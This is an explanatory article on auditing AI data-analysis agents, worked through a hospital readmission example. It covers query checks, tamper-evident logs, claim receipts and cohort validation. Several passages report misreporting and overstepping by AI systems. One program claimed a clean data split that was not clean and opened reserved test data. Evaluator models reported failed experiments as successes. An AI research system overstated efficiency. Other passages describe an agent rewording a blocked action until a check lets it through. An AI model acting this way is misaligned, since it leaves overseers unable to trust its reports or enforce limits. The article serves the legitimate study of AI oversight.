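In words, the column has at least one value but not too many to list, and the list contains each value exactly once. The hospital's discharge column has three values: "home", "care facility" and "died". If the agent asks for patients whose status equals "alive", RADAR rejects the query and returns the three real values. Without the check, the query would run and return no patients.

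The rule, as RADAR describes it, covers only tests of equality. Suppose the agent instead asks for patients whose status is *not* "deceased". The table uses "died", so the filter removes nobody and all 850 patients stay in the analysis. The rule wouldn't apply, but a reviewer could spot the mistake from the execution record, which would show 850 rows both before and after the filter.

RADAR also rejects queries that name columns absent from every input, and it prompts for a matching rule when a query combines tables without one. When a result is empty, RADAR inspects the values and keys involved and reports what it finds, but leaves the decision to the agent because an empty result can be correct.

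#### Results on 1,054 tasks

The developers tested RADAR on three existing sets of problems. KramaBench has 104 questions in six fields, including archaeology and law, and the agent must find the relevant files in a large mixed collection. DA-Code has 500 tasks in data preparation, machine learning and exploratory analysis. DABStep has 450 questions about financial data. The developers compared RADAR with several other agents, including DS-STAR, which repeatedly checks its own plans. DS-STAR had produced the 405 silent errors described earlier. All the agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

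RADAR made 289 silent errors, 29% fewer than DS-STAR. It failed to deliver an answer on 24 tasks, compared with 84 for DS-STAR. Among tasks with a delivered answer, 28.1% of RADAR's had a silent error, compared with 41.8% of DS-STAR's.

Most of the improvement came from transformation errors, such as combining tables wrongly, which fell from 12.4% of delivered tasks to 3.7%. Errors of scope or selection, such as using the wrong files or records, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6% and made up more than half of RADAR's remaining silent errors. This is probably because a program can detect a bad match between tables from the data, whereas the right set of records depends on the question. Nothing in the hospital's tables marks the 50 deaths as a mistake. A reviewer therefore still has to do most of the checking of cohorts.

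The developers also removed parts of RADAR to see which ones helped. When they replaced the initial evidence from the files with only basic file information, silent errors rose from 289 to 409, slightly more than DS-STAR's 405. The checks were still running, so on their own they gave no advantage over DS-STAR on this measure. When the developers kept the initial evidence but turned off the checks, feedback and automatic repairs, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. Neither experiment removed the operators or the execution records, so it is unclear how much the recording itself contributed. The developers also didn't test whether a reviewer could find errors faster with the records, which matters more for an audit than the agent's score.

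The error counts have other weaknesses. The developers looked for silent errors only in runs that scored zero, so they would have missed mistakes in answers that earned partial credit. They didn't explain who sorted the errors into categories or how. RADAR answered 80.6% of the 72 easy DABStep questions correctly, against 86.1% for DS-STAR, although it did much better than DS-STAR on the hard ones. Even with all its parts in place, RADAR gave a wrong answer without warning on 27% of the tasks.

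### Record for later review, or block during the run?

RADAR does both, but people who work with agents disagree about which deserves more effort. In *The Safeguards Have to Run*, Meiklejohn (2026) draws on his own experience to argue for blocking. He had an autonomous program build a system to recognize songs by the band Goose from live recordings, and gave it written rules for its research.

One rule was to keep training and test data separate. The program was learning whether two recordings were performances of the same song, and it divided the pairs at random, so the same recording could appear in both a training pair and a test pair. The program reported a clean split, but correcting the error lowered the reported accuracy.

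For a second attempt, Meiklejohn wrote a stricter method that reserved all 25 recordings of five songs for a final test. The program opened 22 of them while it was still choosing its method. A label in a data file marked them as reserved, but nothing prevented the program from reading them. He later found 1,120 files from the two abandoned attempts in shared storage. A new analysis had already loaded 131 of these files, though they had little effect on its results.

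Meiklejohn concludes that the program should have stopped each time it broke a rule. In his view, a system that needs a person to reconstruct every data assignment afterwards has only created work for an auditor, not automated research. His strongest example is the reserved recordings. A log could have shown that the program opened them, but the program had already used them to make choices, so no review could make them untouched test data again.

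Nian and colleagues agree that blocking an agent's actions reduces harm, but they argue that auditing is still needed because someone has to explain a blocked action, trace an allowed one and record who overrode a block. In their example, a system blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it, gets approval and sends it. If the log contains only the email that was sent, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent fixed the problem or found a way around the rule. An analysis agent could likewise keep rewording a rejected query until it passed.

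Meiklejohn's case supports recording more strongly than his conclusion suggests. He learned of the leftover files through a later inventory, and one of his complaints is that the program had no record of where each file came from. Without that record, a program can't block files from an abandoned attempt. Blocking also works only for rules that someone thought of in advance and a program can check. The hospital could reject any cohort that contains a patient with the status "died", but only if somebody had already realized that deaths were a problem.

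It is sensible to block steps that would do irreversible damage, such as opening reserved data, and steps that break a clear rule. For choices that require judgment, a good record is more useful, because a block would also stop some reasonable analyses. Meiklejohn's account covers one project, and nobody seems to have compared blocking with recording on the same set of analyses.

### Storage cost and patient privacy

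Recording takes little time. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis's developers measured this delay themselves, but the true delay would have to be a hundred times longer to matter much. RADAR's model calls cost $1.16 for all 104 KramaBench questions, about one cent each, compared with $6.38 for the best-scoring rival.

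Storage can cost more, mainly because of the data. Suppose the hospital's table of stays takes up 2 gigabytes and an agent writes 30 altered versions of it. Keeping every version would take 60 gigabytes for one analysis and 3 terabytes for fifty. Keeping only the original table, the code and a hash of each later version takes less space. A reviewer can then rebuild any version by rerunning the code and compare its hash with the one in the log. This works only if the code writes rows in the same order and file format each time, since a change in either would change the hash.

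Privacy is hard to protect when a log saves every output. Agents often print the first few rows of a table to see what it contains, and in a hospital those rows describe real patients. The log then becomes a second copy of part of the medical records, possibly open to people who aren't allowed to see the originals. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges that stronger evidence means keeping more personal data for longer. It recommends recording no more than necessary and protecting against tampering only the records that the audit depends on.

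For step 14, the hospital could put the query, the row counts and the reason in the main log, and keep the patient ID numbers of the 50 excluded people in its own secure database. The log would also hold the list's hash and a reference to the list. OpenTelemetry similarly recommends keeping sensitive content in separate storage with its own access controls. A reviewer with permission could still check that all 50 had died, while other readers would see only the count.

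Removing names doesn't make a log anonymous. If a filter specifies an age and a discharge date, and the log shows that it matched one patient, that record can identify the patient. Hashing patient numbers offers little protection, because a six-digit number has only a million possible values, and a computer can hash them all in seconds and look for matches. Nian and colleagues list redaction, selective recording and restricted access as possible solutions, but they have not established which would preserve enough detail for an audit.

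## Testing the record and tracing reported numbers back to it

An auditor who has the report, the saved files and the evidence log should first test that the log is complete and unaltered, then rerun the saved code on the saved data, and finally trace each reported number to the output, code and rows it came from. The order matters because each check relies on the one before it. An edited log could point the auditor to the wrong script, and if a script doesn't reproduce a result, the auditor can't use it to explain where the result came from.

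| Check | What the auditor finds | What it probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A table has 850 rows when one step writes it and 847 when the next step reads it | The log is missing a step |
| Log | An entry no longer matches its stored hash | Someone changed the entry after the run |
| Re-execution | An input file's hash differs from the one in the log | The auditor has different data, so a different result is no evidence against the code |
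| Re-execution | The inputs match but the result differs | The saved code, software versions or random seeds aren't the ones the agent used |
| Tracing | The reported number is in no output file | The agent calculated it outside the recorded steps, copied it wrongly or made it up |
| Tracing | The number is only in an older output file | The agent changed the analysis but not the report |
| Tracing | The number comes from a different table than the report describes | The report and the estimate concern different patients |

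### Gaps in the log

An auditor can often detect a missing step from the entries around it. Step numbers should have no gaps, and every table that a step reads should have the same hash as an original file or the output of an earlier step. The auditor can also check the files in the folder against the log. A results file whose hash isn't in the log came from an unrecorded step.

These checks can miss a discarded regression, because no later step depends on it. To find it, the auditor needs a second record kept by different software, such as the model provider's count of requests. If the provider counted 61 requests and the log accounts for 60, the auditor should find out what happened in the missing request before going further.

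A gap in the record doesn't prove that anyone hid anything, because the recording tool may have missed a command. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a recording tool for OpenAI's Codex that receives a signal when the agent starts or finishes a command. Some commands may not trigger the signal, so the tool also keeps a full copy of the transcript and lists any lines it couldn't interpret.

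### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

In a *hash chain*, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If *cᵢ* is the content of entry *i* and *H* is the function that computes hashes, the hash of entry *i* is

*hᵢ* = *H*(*i*, *cᵢ*, *hᵢ*₋₁).

If someone changes "50 removed" to "45 removed" in step 14 of the hospital log, the new content no longer produces the stored hash *h*₁₄. If they also replace *h*₁₄, the check fails at step 15, which still contains the old hash. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every hash from step 14 to the end.

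*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small Python library that chains entries in this way. The library also links each entry to the earlier ones it depends on, so a reviewer can pick a conclusion and list everything that led to it. To test the chain, Nakrani damaged 2,000 logs: 500 by editing a field, 500 by swapping two entries, 500 by deleting one and 500 by inserting a false one. The library detected the damage every time. Recording an entry took about 22 microseconds, and checking a log of 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds.

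The perfect score mostly confirms that Nakrani programmed the chain correctly, since the mathematics already implies that these changes will be detected. A simple chain can't reveal that its last entries were deleted, because every remaining hash still matches, so the deletions in the test presumably came earlier in the log. Anyone who controls the file can also hide a change by recomputing the whole chain. Nakrani suggests sending the latest hash to an independent time-stamping service, which AuditWeave doesn't yet do. The hospital could get much the same protection if its harness emailed the final hash and the number of entries to the reviewer as soon as the run ended.

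A chain can't show that an entry was true when the agent or software wrote it, or that every analysis was logged. If the filter in step 14 removed 45 patients but the entry gives 50, the chain preserves the wrong number. The chain is also intact if nobody logged the regression with the p-value of 0.20. AuditWeave's links between entries have the same weakness, because the program that records a step also declares which earlier steps it used, and the library doesn't check the declaration.

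### Logs written by the agent and logs written by the runtime

How far an auditor can trust an intact log therefore depends on who wrote it. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI agents attempt four machine-learning research projects, with Claude Code running the experiments. They told Claude Code to log each session, listing the work it completed, its technical decisions and the reasons for them, and the exact names of files it created or changed. They also told it not to "delete, overwrite, or summarise previous session logs".

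The agent could still write to the folder that held the old logs, so only the wording of the instruction protected them. The agent also chose what counted as a decision and wrote the log after seeing the results. In the hospital run, such a log might describe the two regressions as "refined the model", which is true but useless to an auditor.

Trehan and Chopra's experience is a good reason not to rely on what an agent writes about its work. The models that evaluated their experiments repeatedly reported success when the experiments had plainly failed. They traced this to the evaluators' use of report files that the agent had written, and now recommend checking the raw logs and data instead. They ran only four projects, with models from 2025, and didn't count how often the evaluators made this error.

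Alternatively, the runtime, here the harness, can write a log that records commands whether or not the agent considers them important. The auditor can compare this log with the agent's own to look for commands the agent left out. The agent's log is still worth keeping because it records the agent's reasons.

#### OpenSAFELY's public job log

OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on patients' electronic health records, already keeps a log that the researchers don't write. They write code without seeing the real records, then ask the platform to run it. According to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024), the platform automatically records every action, including what it does, who requested it and when.

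Anyone can read OpenSAFELY's *Event log* online. It lists the status, project, user, number of jobs and start time of each request, including those that failed. One view from September 2025 includes a University of Bristol request about events following COVID-19 that was still running, with 836 of its 896 jobs complete. OpenSAFELY's *User, project, and organisation Event Logs added* (2023) describes the list as a log of every request ever run, and the OpenSAFELY site links to the code.

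According to its documentation, OpenSAFELY runs each job in a new, empty folder. It copies in the researcher's files, runs the code, keeps the outputs the researcher specified, saves a log file and deletes the folder. Anything a deleted notebook cell left in memory therefore can't affect the result.

The log covers all activity on real patient data, but not the work that researchers do on dummy data beforehand. That gap is fairly harmless, because dummy data can't reveal a drug's real effect. A greater limitation is that one request can fit many models, so an auditor has to read the code to find out how many estimates a researcher saw. The log also doesn't include the reasons for analytic choices.

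OpenSAFELY can publish the list because its tools prevent researchers from viewing the raw data (Bennett Institute, 2021). The detailed log files, however, can contain small amounts of patient-level data with direct identifiers replaced, according to OpenSAFELY's *Log File Security Policy*, so people view logs from real data only inside the secure environment.

A hospital could use the same arrangement for an analysis agent. The agent would write its code against a dummy table and submit jobs, and the platform would log each access to the real data. But the agent couldn't browse the real rows, so it might not notice a strange code in the discharge column until an output looked wrong.

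#### The US rule on electronic records

US regulations already require logs of this kind in some settings. The current text of 21 CFR Part 11, the Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records, calls for "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that independently record when operators create, modify or delete electronic records (eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations). The Code of Federal Regulations (2003) contains the same requirement and also says that a change must not obscure earlier information.

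Part 11 probably wouldn't cover the hospital's internal question about readmissions, since it applies to records that the agency's regulations require, such as those in a drug trial. If it did, the agent couldn't save its second regression over the first. The agent's own session log also doesn't seem to meet the requirement to record actions "independently". Even a log that met the requirement may not explain why an analyst dropped 50 patients, because the requirement concerns actions and times.

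### Re-executing the saved code

The auditor should first hash the input files and compare the hashes with the log, then rerun the analysis in an empty folder with the recorded software versions and seeds. Comparing every intermediate table as well as the final estimate helps, because the first table that differs shows where to look. For example, if the table of 850 patients that goes into step 14 matches the record but the table of 800 that comes out doesn't, the problem is in that step.

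Small numerical differences don't always indicate an error. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared calculations on healthy hardware and found that the ten highest-ranked items differed for 174 queries. When they turned off one low-precision setting, the same ten items appeared in every case. An auditor should therefore decide in advance how large a difference to accept. A change in the tenth decimal place of a readmission rate doesn't matter, but a change that small could determine which of two nearly tied patients an agent selects.

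Rerunning the analysis on a different computer can also reveal hardware faults. Yi and colleagues studied graphics processors that produced plausible but wrong numbers without any warning. An evidence log would have preserved those wrong numbers, and rerunning the code on the same faulty machine might repeat the error.

### From a reported number to its rows

Suppose the hospital's report describes a cohort of 800 patients and states that drug A raises the readmission rate by 2.3 percentage points. The log is complete, its hash chain is intact, and re-execution returns 2.3. The auditor then traces the number:

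```
report:   "800 patients ... 2.3 percentage points"
output:   results.csv, line 2, written by step 19
code:     compare.py, as saved at step 18
input:    cohort_850 (hash 7c1e...), written by step 11
rows:     300 treated,   75 readmitted = 25.0%
          550 untreated, 125 readmitted = 22.7%
```

Step 14 removed the 50 patients who died, as its entry records, but the script in step 19 read the older table. The report therefore describes a group that excludes these patients but gives a result that includes them. With the right table, the difference is zero. The auditor could find this error only by checking which table the script had read.

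Agents often report results that can't be traced to the logs. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of papers that leading agents wrote on open research problems, and most of the papers contained such results.

A sentence can be wrong even when every number in it traces correctly to the record. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe a project in which The AI Scientist, an automated research system, set out to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. The system's paper still claimed "improved training efficiency". An auditor who checked only the figures could have missed this, so each claim needs to be compared with the estimand as well as the output.

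### Tools that connect claims to evidence

Tracing fifty numbers by hand is slow, and several researchers have tried to build the links automatically.

#### LEDGER's graphs

LEDGER, the recording tool for Codex, builds a graph that links a report's claims to the work behind them. An ordinary program sorts the transcript into records of messages, commands and outputs. A language model then groups the records into pieces of work and adds labelled links. For instance, a script *uses* a table and *produces* a plot, and the plot *supports* a claim. A reviewer can follow the links back from a claim and open the original record at any point.

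Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent had to clean a table of hourly air-quality readings and find the hour when each pollutant peaked. Its first script crashed because an optional software package was missing. The graph linked the crash to the repair, the successful second run and the final report, along with a table of missing values that the reviewer could check. In the other session, the agent added a function to a software library, and the graph showed which test covered which part of the new code.

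Both demonstrations make LEDGER look useful, but the researchers didn't measure how many links were correct or whether reviewers found more errors with the graph than with the transcript. They warn that the language model's links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. Data analysis is particularly difficult for LEDGER because it identifies files from the text of commands and outputs. A command such as `python compare.py` doesn't name the table the script opens, so the graph could miss the link to the 850 patients. Kim and colleagues suggest having software track tables and columns directly.

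#### Receipts for claims

A report and a log can each be genuine and still not belong together. The hospital might run its agent on Monday with the 50 deaths included and on Tuesday without them, then file Monday's report with Tuesday's log. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, propose a *receipt* that ties a claim to one particular run. In simplified form, it is a single hash

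*R* = *H*(*E*, *c*, *p*, *S*, *v*),

where *E* is a hash of all the events up to the answer, in order, *c* is a hash of the claim, *p* is the claim's position in the answer, *S* is the evidence it cites and *v* identifies the version of the source. If someone swaps any of these for a version from another run, the receipt no longer matches.

Hu and colleagues tried 1,280 such swaps, and their checker caught 1,275. When they moved a claim from one run to another, ordinary citations with a separate log exposed 18% of the swaps. Giving the citations and the log the same run number raised this to 23%, and using the receipt raised it to 99%.

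A valid receipt shows that the agent made the claim and cited the evidence, but the evidence may not support the claim. Hu and colleagues illustrated this with a simple rule that accepts a claim if at least half its words appear in the evidence. The rule accepted all 16 misleading claims written to fool it, and it would also accept "drug A lowered readmissions by 2.3 points" given the evidence "drug A raised readmissions by 2.3 points". A stricter rule that checks for contradictions reduced wrongly accepted claims from 32% to 7% on 384 pairs of claims and evidence that people had judged independently. The main tests used questions about documents, so it is unclear how well either rule would handle regression tables. The receipts are also reliable only if the recorder is honest.

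Judging from the designs, the tools would handle four faults in the hospital audit as follows:

| Fault | AuditWeave | Actions with Receipts | LEDGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits step 14 after the run | Detects it unless they rewrite the whole chain | Detects it if the original receipt survives | Has no check for it |
| Someone files the report with another run's log | Has no check for it | Detects it | A reviewer might notice while following links |
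| The script reads the 850 patients instead of the 800 | A reviewer can see it if the recorded link is right | Accepts the receipt | A reviewer can see it if the model drew the right link |
| Nobody recorded a regression | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

#### Measuring how easy a report is to audit

Rasheed and colleagues propose a standard for scoring the links between claims and evidence, whichever tool makes them. It has four measures:

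- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports.
- *Audit effort* is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

If the hospital's report contained ten numbers and nine traced back to the original tables, its coverage would be 0.9. The paper's example has four sources and three claims about a method for improving AI answers. Adding explicit reasoning steps raises coverage from 0.33 to 1 and soundness from 0.25 to 1. These values illustrate the measures and are not evidence that real systems would improve as much.

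Contradiction transparency is the hardest measure to apply because the auditor has to know about every conflict to calculate the share that the agent reported. If the agent concealed the regression with the p-value of 0.20, the auditor wouldn't count its conflict with the second regression, and the score would be too high.

Rasheed and colleagues argue that ordinary logs are not enough. The logs from The AI Scientist, they say, showed what had run but not why the system called the result efficient, and evaluators needed hours to work out what had gone wrong. Under their definition, an agent's work is auditable only if checking it takes far less effort than producing it, and a system fails if the reviewer has to rerun experiments. That standard seems reasonable for a long laboratory experiment but is too strict for data analysis, where rerunning a saved script may take seconds and gives better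 evidence than any graph.

### Recovering decisions from a raw transcript

Some runs leave a full transcript but no log of decisions. Luthra and colleagues had this problem with three X-ray experiments, in which one scientist directed a team of Claude Code agents for more than 50 hours. The agents controlled the instrument, analyzed the images and chose where to measure next. Afterwards, the researchers used a language model to work out who had proposed, decided and corrected what.

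The model first labelled each message twice, without seeing who had sent it, using two differently worded prompts. The labels were idea, decision, finding, correction or something else. Two separate passes then listed the events in the relevant messages. The pipeline kept an event if both passes found it or if two of three further checks confirmed it. It also linked decisions to the ideas behind them, the code edits that carried them out and the results of those edits, and it kept a link if two of three checks supported it.

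In one chain, the scientist wanted measurements as little as 0.01 millimetres apart, and the lead agent confirmed that setting. The scientist later saw on a plot that the positions still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid. Another agent found that the code wasn't applying the setting and fixed it. Before the fix, a log entry giving the minimum step as 0.01 millimetres would have matched the setting but misled readers about the actual spacing of the measurements.

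The researchers compared the labels with human judgements using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the share of items on which two raters agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. On the main purpose of 60 messages, the pipeline scored 0.44 with one person and 0.48 with another. The two people scored 0.47 with each other, so the pipeline agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. The sample deliberately included 17 hard cases, which probably lowered all three scores. For sorting 86 events into practical matters and matters of method or science, the pipeline scored 0.65 with a human annotator.

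Whole chains are more relevant to an audit, and a chain counts as correct only if every link and every named contributor is right. A human annotator confirmed 62% to 86% of the chains, depending on the type of chain and the experiment. Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that individual links are uncertain and rely on overall shares, such as their finding that about half of all decisions drew on another participant's input.

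With errors in up to 38% of chains, an auditor of one analysis can't accept a recovered decision without reading the messages behind it. The method is still useful as an index to a long transcript. If it points to three messages about the hospital's 50 deaths, the auditor can read those first. But the confirmation rates cover only chains that the pipeline found, so an empty search doesn't show that the agent never discussed the deaths.

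Recovering a decision also may not reveal the reason for it. Luthra and colleagues cite work by Kalinin and others, who reconstructed records from a microscope but couldn't fully determine why the operators made their choices.

### Testing what drove a decision

A log can record that an agent read and cited a piece of evidence before making a decision, even if the evidence had no effect on that decision. An auditor can test for an effect by changing the evidence and seeing whether the decision changes. Yi and colleagues did this with agents that searched scientific abstracts and judged whether they supported a claim.

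The faulty graphics processors had produced slightly wrong search scores. Yi and colleagues gave an agent either those scores or the correct ones and kept everything else the same. In both cases, the small model Gemma 3 4B correctly answered that the literature supported a claim about the death of nerve cells. But it cited a different sentence each time, and neither sentence supported the claim. When the researchers restored all the correct scores, the model cited the original sentence again.

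The search scores therefore influenced what the agent cited, but its answer stayed the same whichever sentence it cited. An auditor with only one of the two logs would have seen a correct answer with a citation, and couldn't have told that the answer didn't depend on the cited sentence.

Repeatable changes of this kind occurred for only two claims, with two small models, in cases the researchers had selected because the wrong scores changed the search results. The agents did use the literature. When Yi and colleagues hid the titles and abstracts, the answer changed in 57 of 81 comparisons for one model and 28 of 40 for the other.

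In a second experiment, the recorded values did drive the decisions. An agent using GPT-6.1 Sol received predictions of whether 2,009 compounds might harm the heart and had to choose which to test in the laboratory. Faulty predictions changed 39 decisions. Replacing the prediction file after the agent had read it corrected none of them, because the agent still had the old numbers in its conversation. When the researchers instead returned the agent to a state saved before it had read the file, and then gave it correct numbers, it got all 39 decisions right.

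This result means the evidence log should preserve what the agent saw, since the file on disk may have changed by the time an auditor opens it. A saved copy of the agent's state before each important choice is even more useful, because the auditor can then run the same kind of test.

Suppose the hospital's codebook contains an example filter that removes patients who died. To test whether the example influenced the agent, the auditor could restart the agent several times from just before step 14 with the example deleted, and several times with the codebook unchanged. The unchanged runs are necessary because the agent's choices can vary even between identical runs. If the agent usually keeps the 50 patients without the example and usually removes them with it, the example probably influenced the original choice, whatever reason the agent gave. The test requires that the same model still be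 available, and it covers only influences the auditor thinks to remove.

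## Checking the cohort

Once an auditor has traced the estimate to a group of patients, they can check whether those are the right patients for the question. They start with the estimand, because they can't judge a start date or an exclusion without knowing which effect the hospital wanted to estimate. They then check the code lists, the start date, the exclusions, the missing records and the denominator.

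### The trial that the analysis imitates

A practical way to pin down the estimand is to describe the experiment the hospital would run if it could. Epidemiologists call this *target trial emulation*. Hernán and Robins proposed the framework in 2016, and a review, *Implementation of the trial emulation approach in medical research*, describes its three steps. The analyst defines a causal question about a treatment, writes the protocol of a randomized trial that would answer it, and explains how existing records will stand in for each part. For the hospital, the result might look like this:

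| Part of the protocol | Ideal trial | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | People leaving hospital alive after a stay for heart failure, not already taking drug A | Main diagnosis, discharge status, earlier prescriptions |
| Treatments | Start drug A within 30 days, or don't | Date of first prescription |
| Assignment | Random | Doctors and patients chose, so the analysis has to adjust for differences |
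| Follow-up | From discharge to day 90 | Discharge date and the next 90 days |
| Outcome | Any return to hospital | A later row in the table of stays |
| Contrast | Share who return if all start, minus share if none do | The same difference, after adjustment |

The auditor can compare each entry in the last column with a line of the agent's code. The auditor can also use the protocol to find cases that a one-sentence description of the method leaves out, such as a patient who returns on day 12 without having started the drug. If the agent never wrote a protocol, the auditor can work one out from the code and ask the hospital whether it describes the trial they intended.

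A study based on existing records is still observational, even with a good protocol. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation" because observational data can't reproduce random assignment or blinding. Even *Invited commentary*, which calls for wider use of target trial emulation, warns that the results are invalid without suitable data and adjustment. The protocol can reveal a badly chosen start date, but the data will still lack any measure of illness that the hospital never recorded.

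### Code lists for disease and treatment

Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), so an agent has to search for heart failure using a list of codes. In the tenth edition, most heart failure codes begin with I50. But under US coding rules, a patient admitted for heart failure who also has high blood pressure usually gets I11.0 as the main diagnosis, with an I50 code second. An agent that looks for I50 only in the main position would wrongly exclude that patient.

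*EHR-Complex* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on questions about MIMIC-IV, a database of about 365,000 hospital patients. Failure to match a medical term to the right codes accounted for 28.6% of the errors by Kimi-K2.5 and 32.1% of those by GPT-4.1. In one run, an agent looked up ileus, a condition in which the bowel stops moving its contents. It found codes from the ninth and tenth editions of the International Classification of Diseases, then searched for only three from the tenth, although the ninth-edition codes were more common in the data. A reviewer could catch this error by comparing the codes the agent found with those in the query that followed.

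A list can also be too broad. One question was about patients with asthma code J45909 and a later prescription for acetaminophen. The agent included all asthma codes and any drug name containing "acetaminophen", and counted 33 patients instead of 15. Widening the diagnosis was a mistake, because the question was limited to one code. The drug match is more debatable, since a hospital may list one drug under several names and an analyst might prefer to include them all.

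To check a cohort, an auditor needs the full code list and the number of patients that each code adds. In *ASCENT*, Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent system at the drug company Bayer with a tool that reports these counts. In real projects, they found that automatic searches sometimes made a disease definition too broad, and that seemingly complete code lists sometimes omitted codes used in the database. A count of zero can indicate a formatting mistake. For example, the MIMIC-IV database stores codes without dots, so a search for 250.00 finds nobody, while 25000 finds patients with diabetes.

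The treatment needs the same check. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a query can run successfully but use the wrong source of treatment data, such as drug orders when the study concerns doses patients received. In the hospital example, a prescription for drug A doesn't prove that the patient collected or took it.

#### Groups that depend on a sequence of events

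Some disease groups depend on what happened to a patient and in what order, so a code list can't define them. *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors* (Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three small language models could sort intensive-care patients into eight groups by the breathing support they received. Patients in one group began with a mask and later needed a tube in the airway.

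Two reviewers read each model's explanations for 80 patient histories and found illogical reasoning from all three models. A common mistake was to assume that any mention of a ventilator meant the patient had a breathing tube, although some patients on ventilators use a mask. Reviewers also found faulty reasoning in responses that gave the right group, so a correct label doesn't show that the explanation is sound.

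These results are a better guide to the kinds of error to look for than to how often they occur, because the reviewers often disagreed about which responses contained errors, and the models were heavily compressed and worked from prepared histories rather than as agents with access to the database. But even a low error rate can badly distort a small group. Of 159,701 patients, 132,222 had none of the three types of support, and only 186 moved from a tube to high-flow oxygen through the nose. If a model wrongly added 0.2% of the patients without support to the group of 186, the 264 misplaced patients would outnumber the real members.

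### When follow-up starts

The hospital example does not yet include when patients start drug A. Suppose 80 of the 800 patients return to hospital within 30 days, before they can start the drug. For simplicity, assume that nobody who starts it returns in those 30 days. Of the other 720 patients, 300 start the drug and 420 don't. From day 31 to day 90, 50 of the 300 and 70 of the 420 return. The total is still 200 readmissions, but this split replaces the 75 and 125 used earlier.

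An agent might sort patients by whether they started the drug within 30 days, then count every readmission since discharge. The 80 early returns all land in the untreated group:

| Comparison | Started drug A | Did not start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From discharge | 50/300 = 16.7% | 150/500 = 30.0% | −13.3 points |
| From day 30, among patients not yet readmitted | 50/300 = 16.7% | 70/420 = 16.7% | 0 |

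The first comparison makes a useless drug look highly effective. Patients had to stay out of hospital long enough to start drug A, so the treated group could have no early readmissions. The name of this error, *immortal time bias*, comes from survival studies, in which treated patients can't have died before treatment began. *Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* (2026) explains that it can affect any non-fatal outcome when the treatment group depends only on what patients received before the outcome. Delayed treatment is common in medical records, and *Estimating Treatment Effects in Complex Disease Dynamics* (2026) calls the resulting immortal time inherent to many observational settings.

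Two entries in the hospital log would reveal the problem:

```
step 15   treated = first drug A prescription
                    0 to 30 days after discharge
          rows: 800 in, 800 out (300 treated, 500 untreated)

step 16   readmitted = next admission
                       1 to 90 days after discharge
          rows: 800 in, 800 out (200 readmitted)
```

The two windows overlap from day 1 to day 30, so the agent was still assigning patients to groups after it had begun counting outcomes. The auditor can confirm the error by counting the readmissions up to day 30 in each group. Here there are none among the 300 treated patients and 80 among the 500 untreated ones.

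Starting the comparison at day 30 removes the bias but changes the estimand to the effect over the next 60 days among patients still out of hospital at day 30. If the hospital wants the effect over all 90 days, the analyst can use *clone-censor-weight*. This method puts a copy of every patient in each group at discharge, because their records then fit either treatment plan. A copy leaves the analysis when the patient's record no longer fits that copy's treatment plan, and the remaining copies receive extra weight to represent those that left.

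In the hospital example, the 80 early returns count in both groups. The 300 people who started the drug then represent all 720 patients who reached day 30, so each counts as 720/300 = 2.4 people. The 420 others each count as 720/420 = 1.71. The 90-day rates are

started: (80 + 50 × 2.4) / 800 = 25%

did not start: (80 + 70 × 1.71) / 800 = 25%.

The difference is again zero. These simple weights work only because, in the invented data, starting the drug is unrelated to a patient's risk. Real analyses have to estimate the weights from patient characteristics. The method can also go wrong when an analyst divides time into coarse intervals. *Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* uses simulations to show that bias can arise when treatment comes before the outcome within the same interval, and proposes a correction.

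An agent can also start from the wrong hospital stay. One question in *EHR-Complex* was about patients who had a particular diagnosis and blood test during their first stay and a microbiology test during their second. The agent used the first stay with that diagnosis and blood test, even if it wasn't the patient's first stay overall, and counted 771 patients instead of 250. In another run, the agent took "a subsequent hospital admission" to mean one within 30 days, a limit that wasn't in the question.

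### Exclusions and their counts

An *exclusion flow table* lists each rule that removed patients, in order, with the number removed and the number left. Reports of clinical trials usually give the same information as a diagram. It helps to add a column for how many of the original patients meet each rule on its own. Suppose 12 of the hospital's patients with a secondary diagnosis also died during their stay:

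| Rule | Patients who meet it | Removed at this step | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis code for heart failure | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Exclude: heart failure only a secondary diagnosis | 150 | 150 | 850 |
| Exclude: died in hospital | 62 | 50 | 800 |

If the agent had removed the deaths first, it would have removed 62 patients in that step and 138 in the next, and still left 800. Without the second column, an auditor who rebuilds the cohort in a different order could mistake the different counts for an error.

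Li and colleagues require both kinds of count in their tests of agents that build cohorts. The agents must also deliver a table that marks which conditions each patient meets. An auditor can then pick ten excluded patients and look up their records, which tests a rule better than checking its total.

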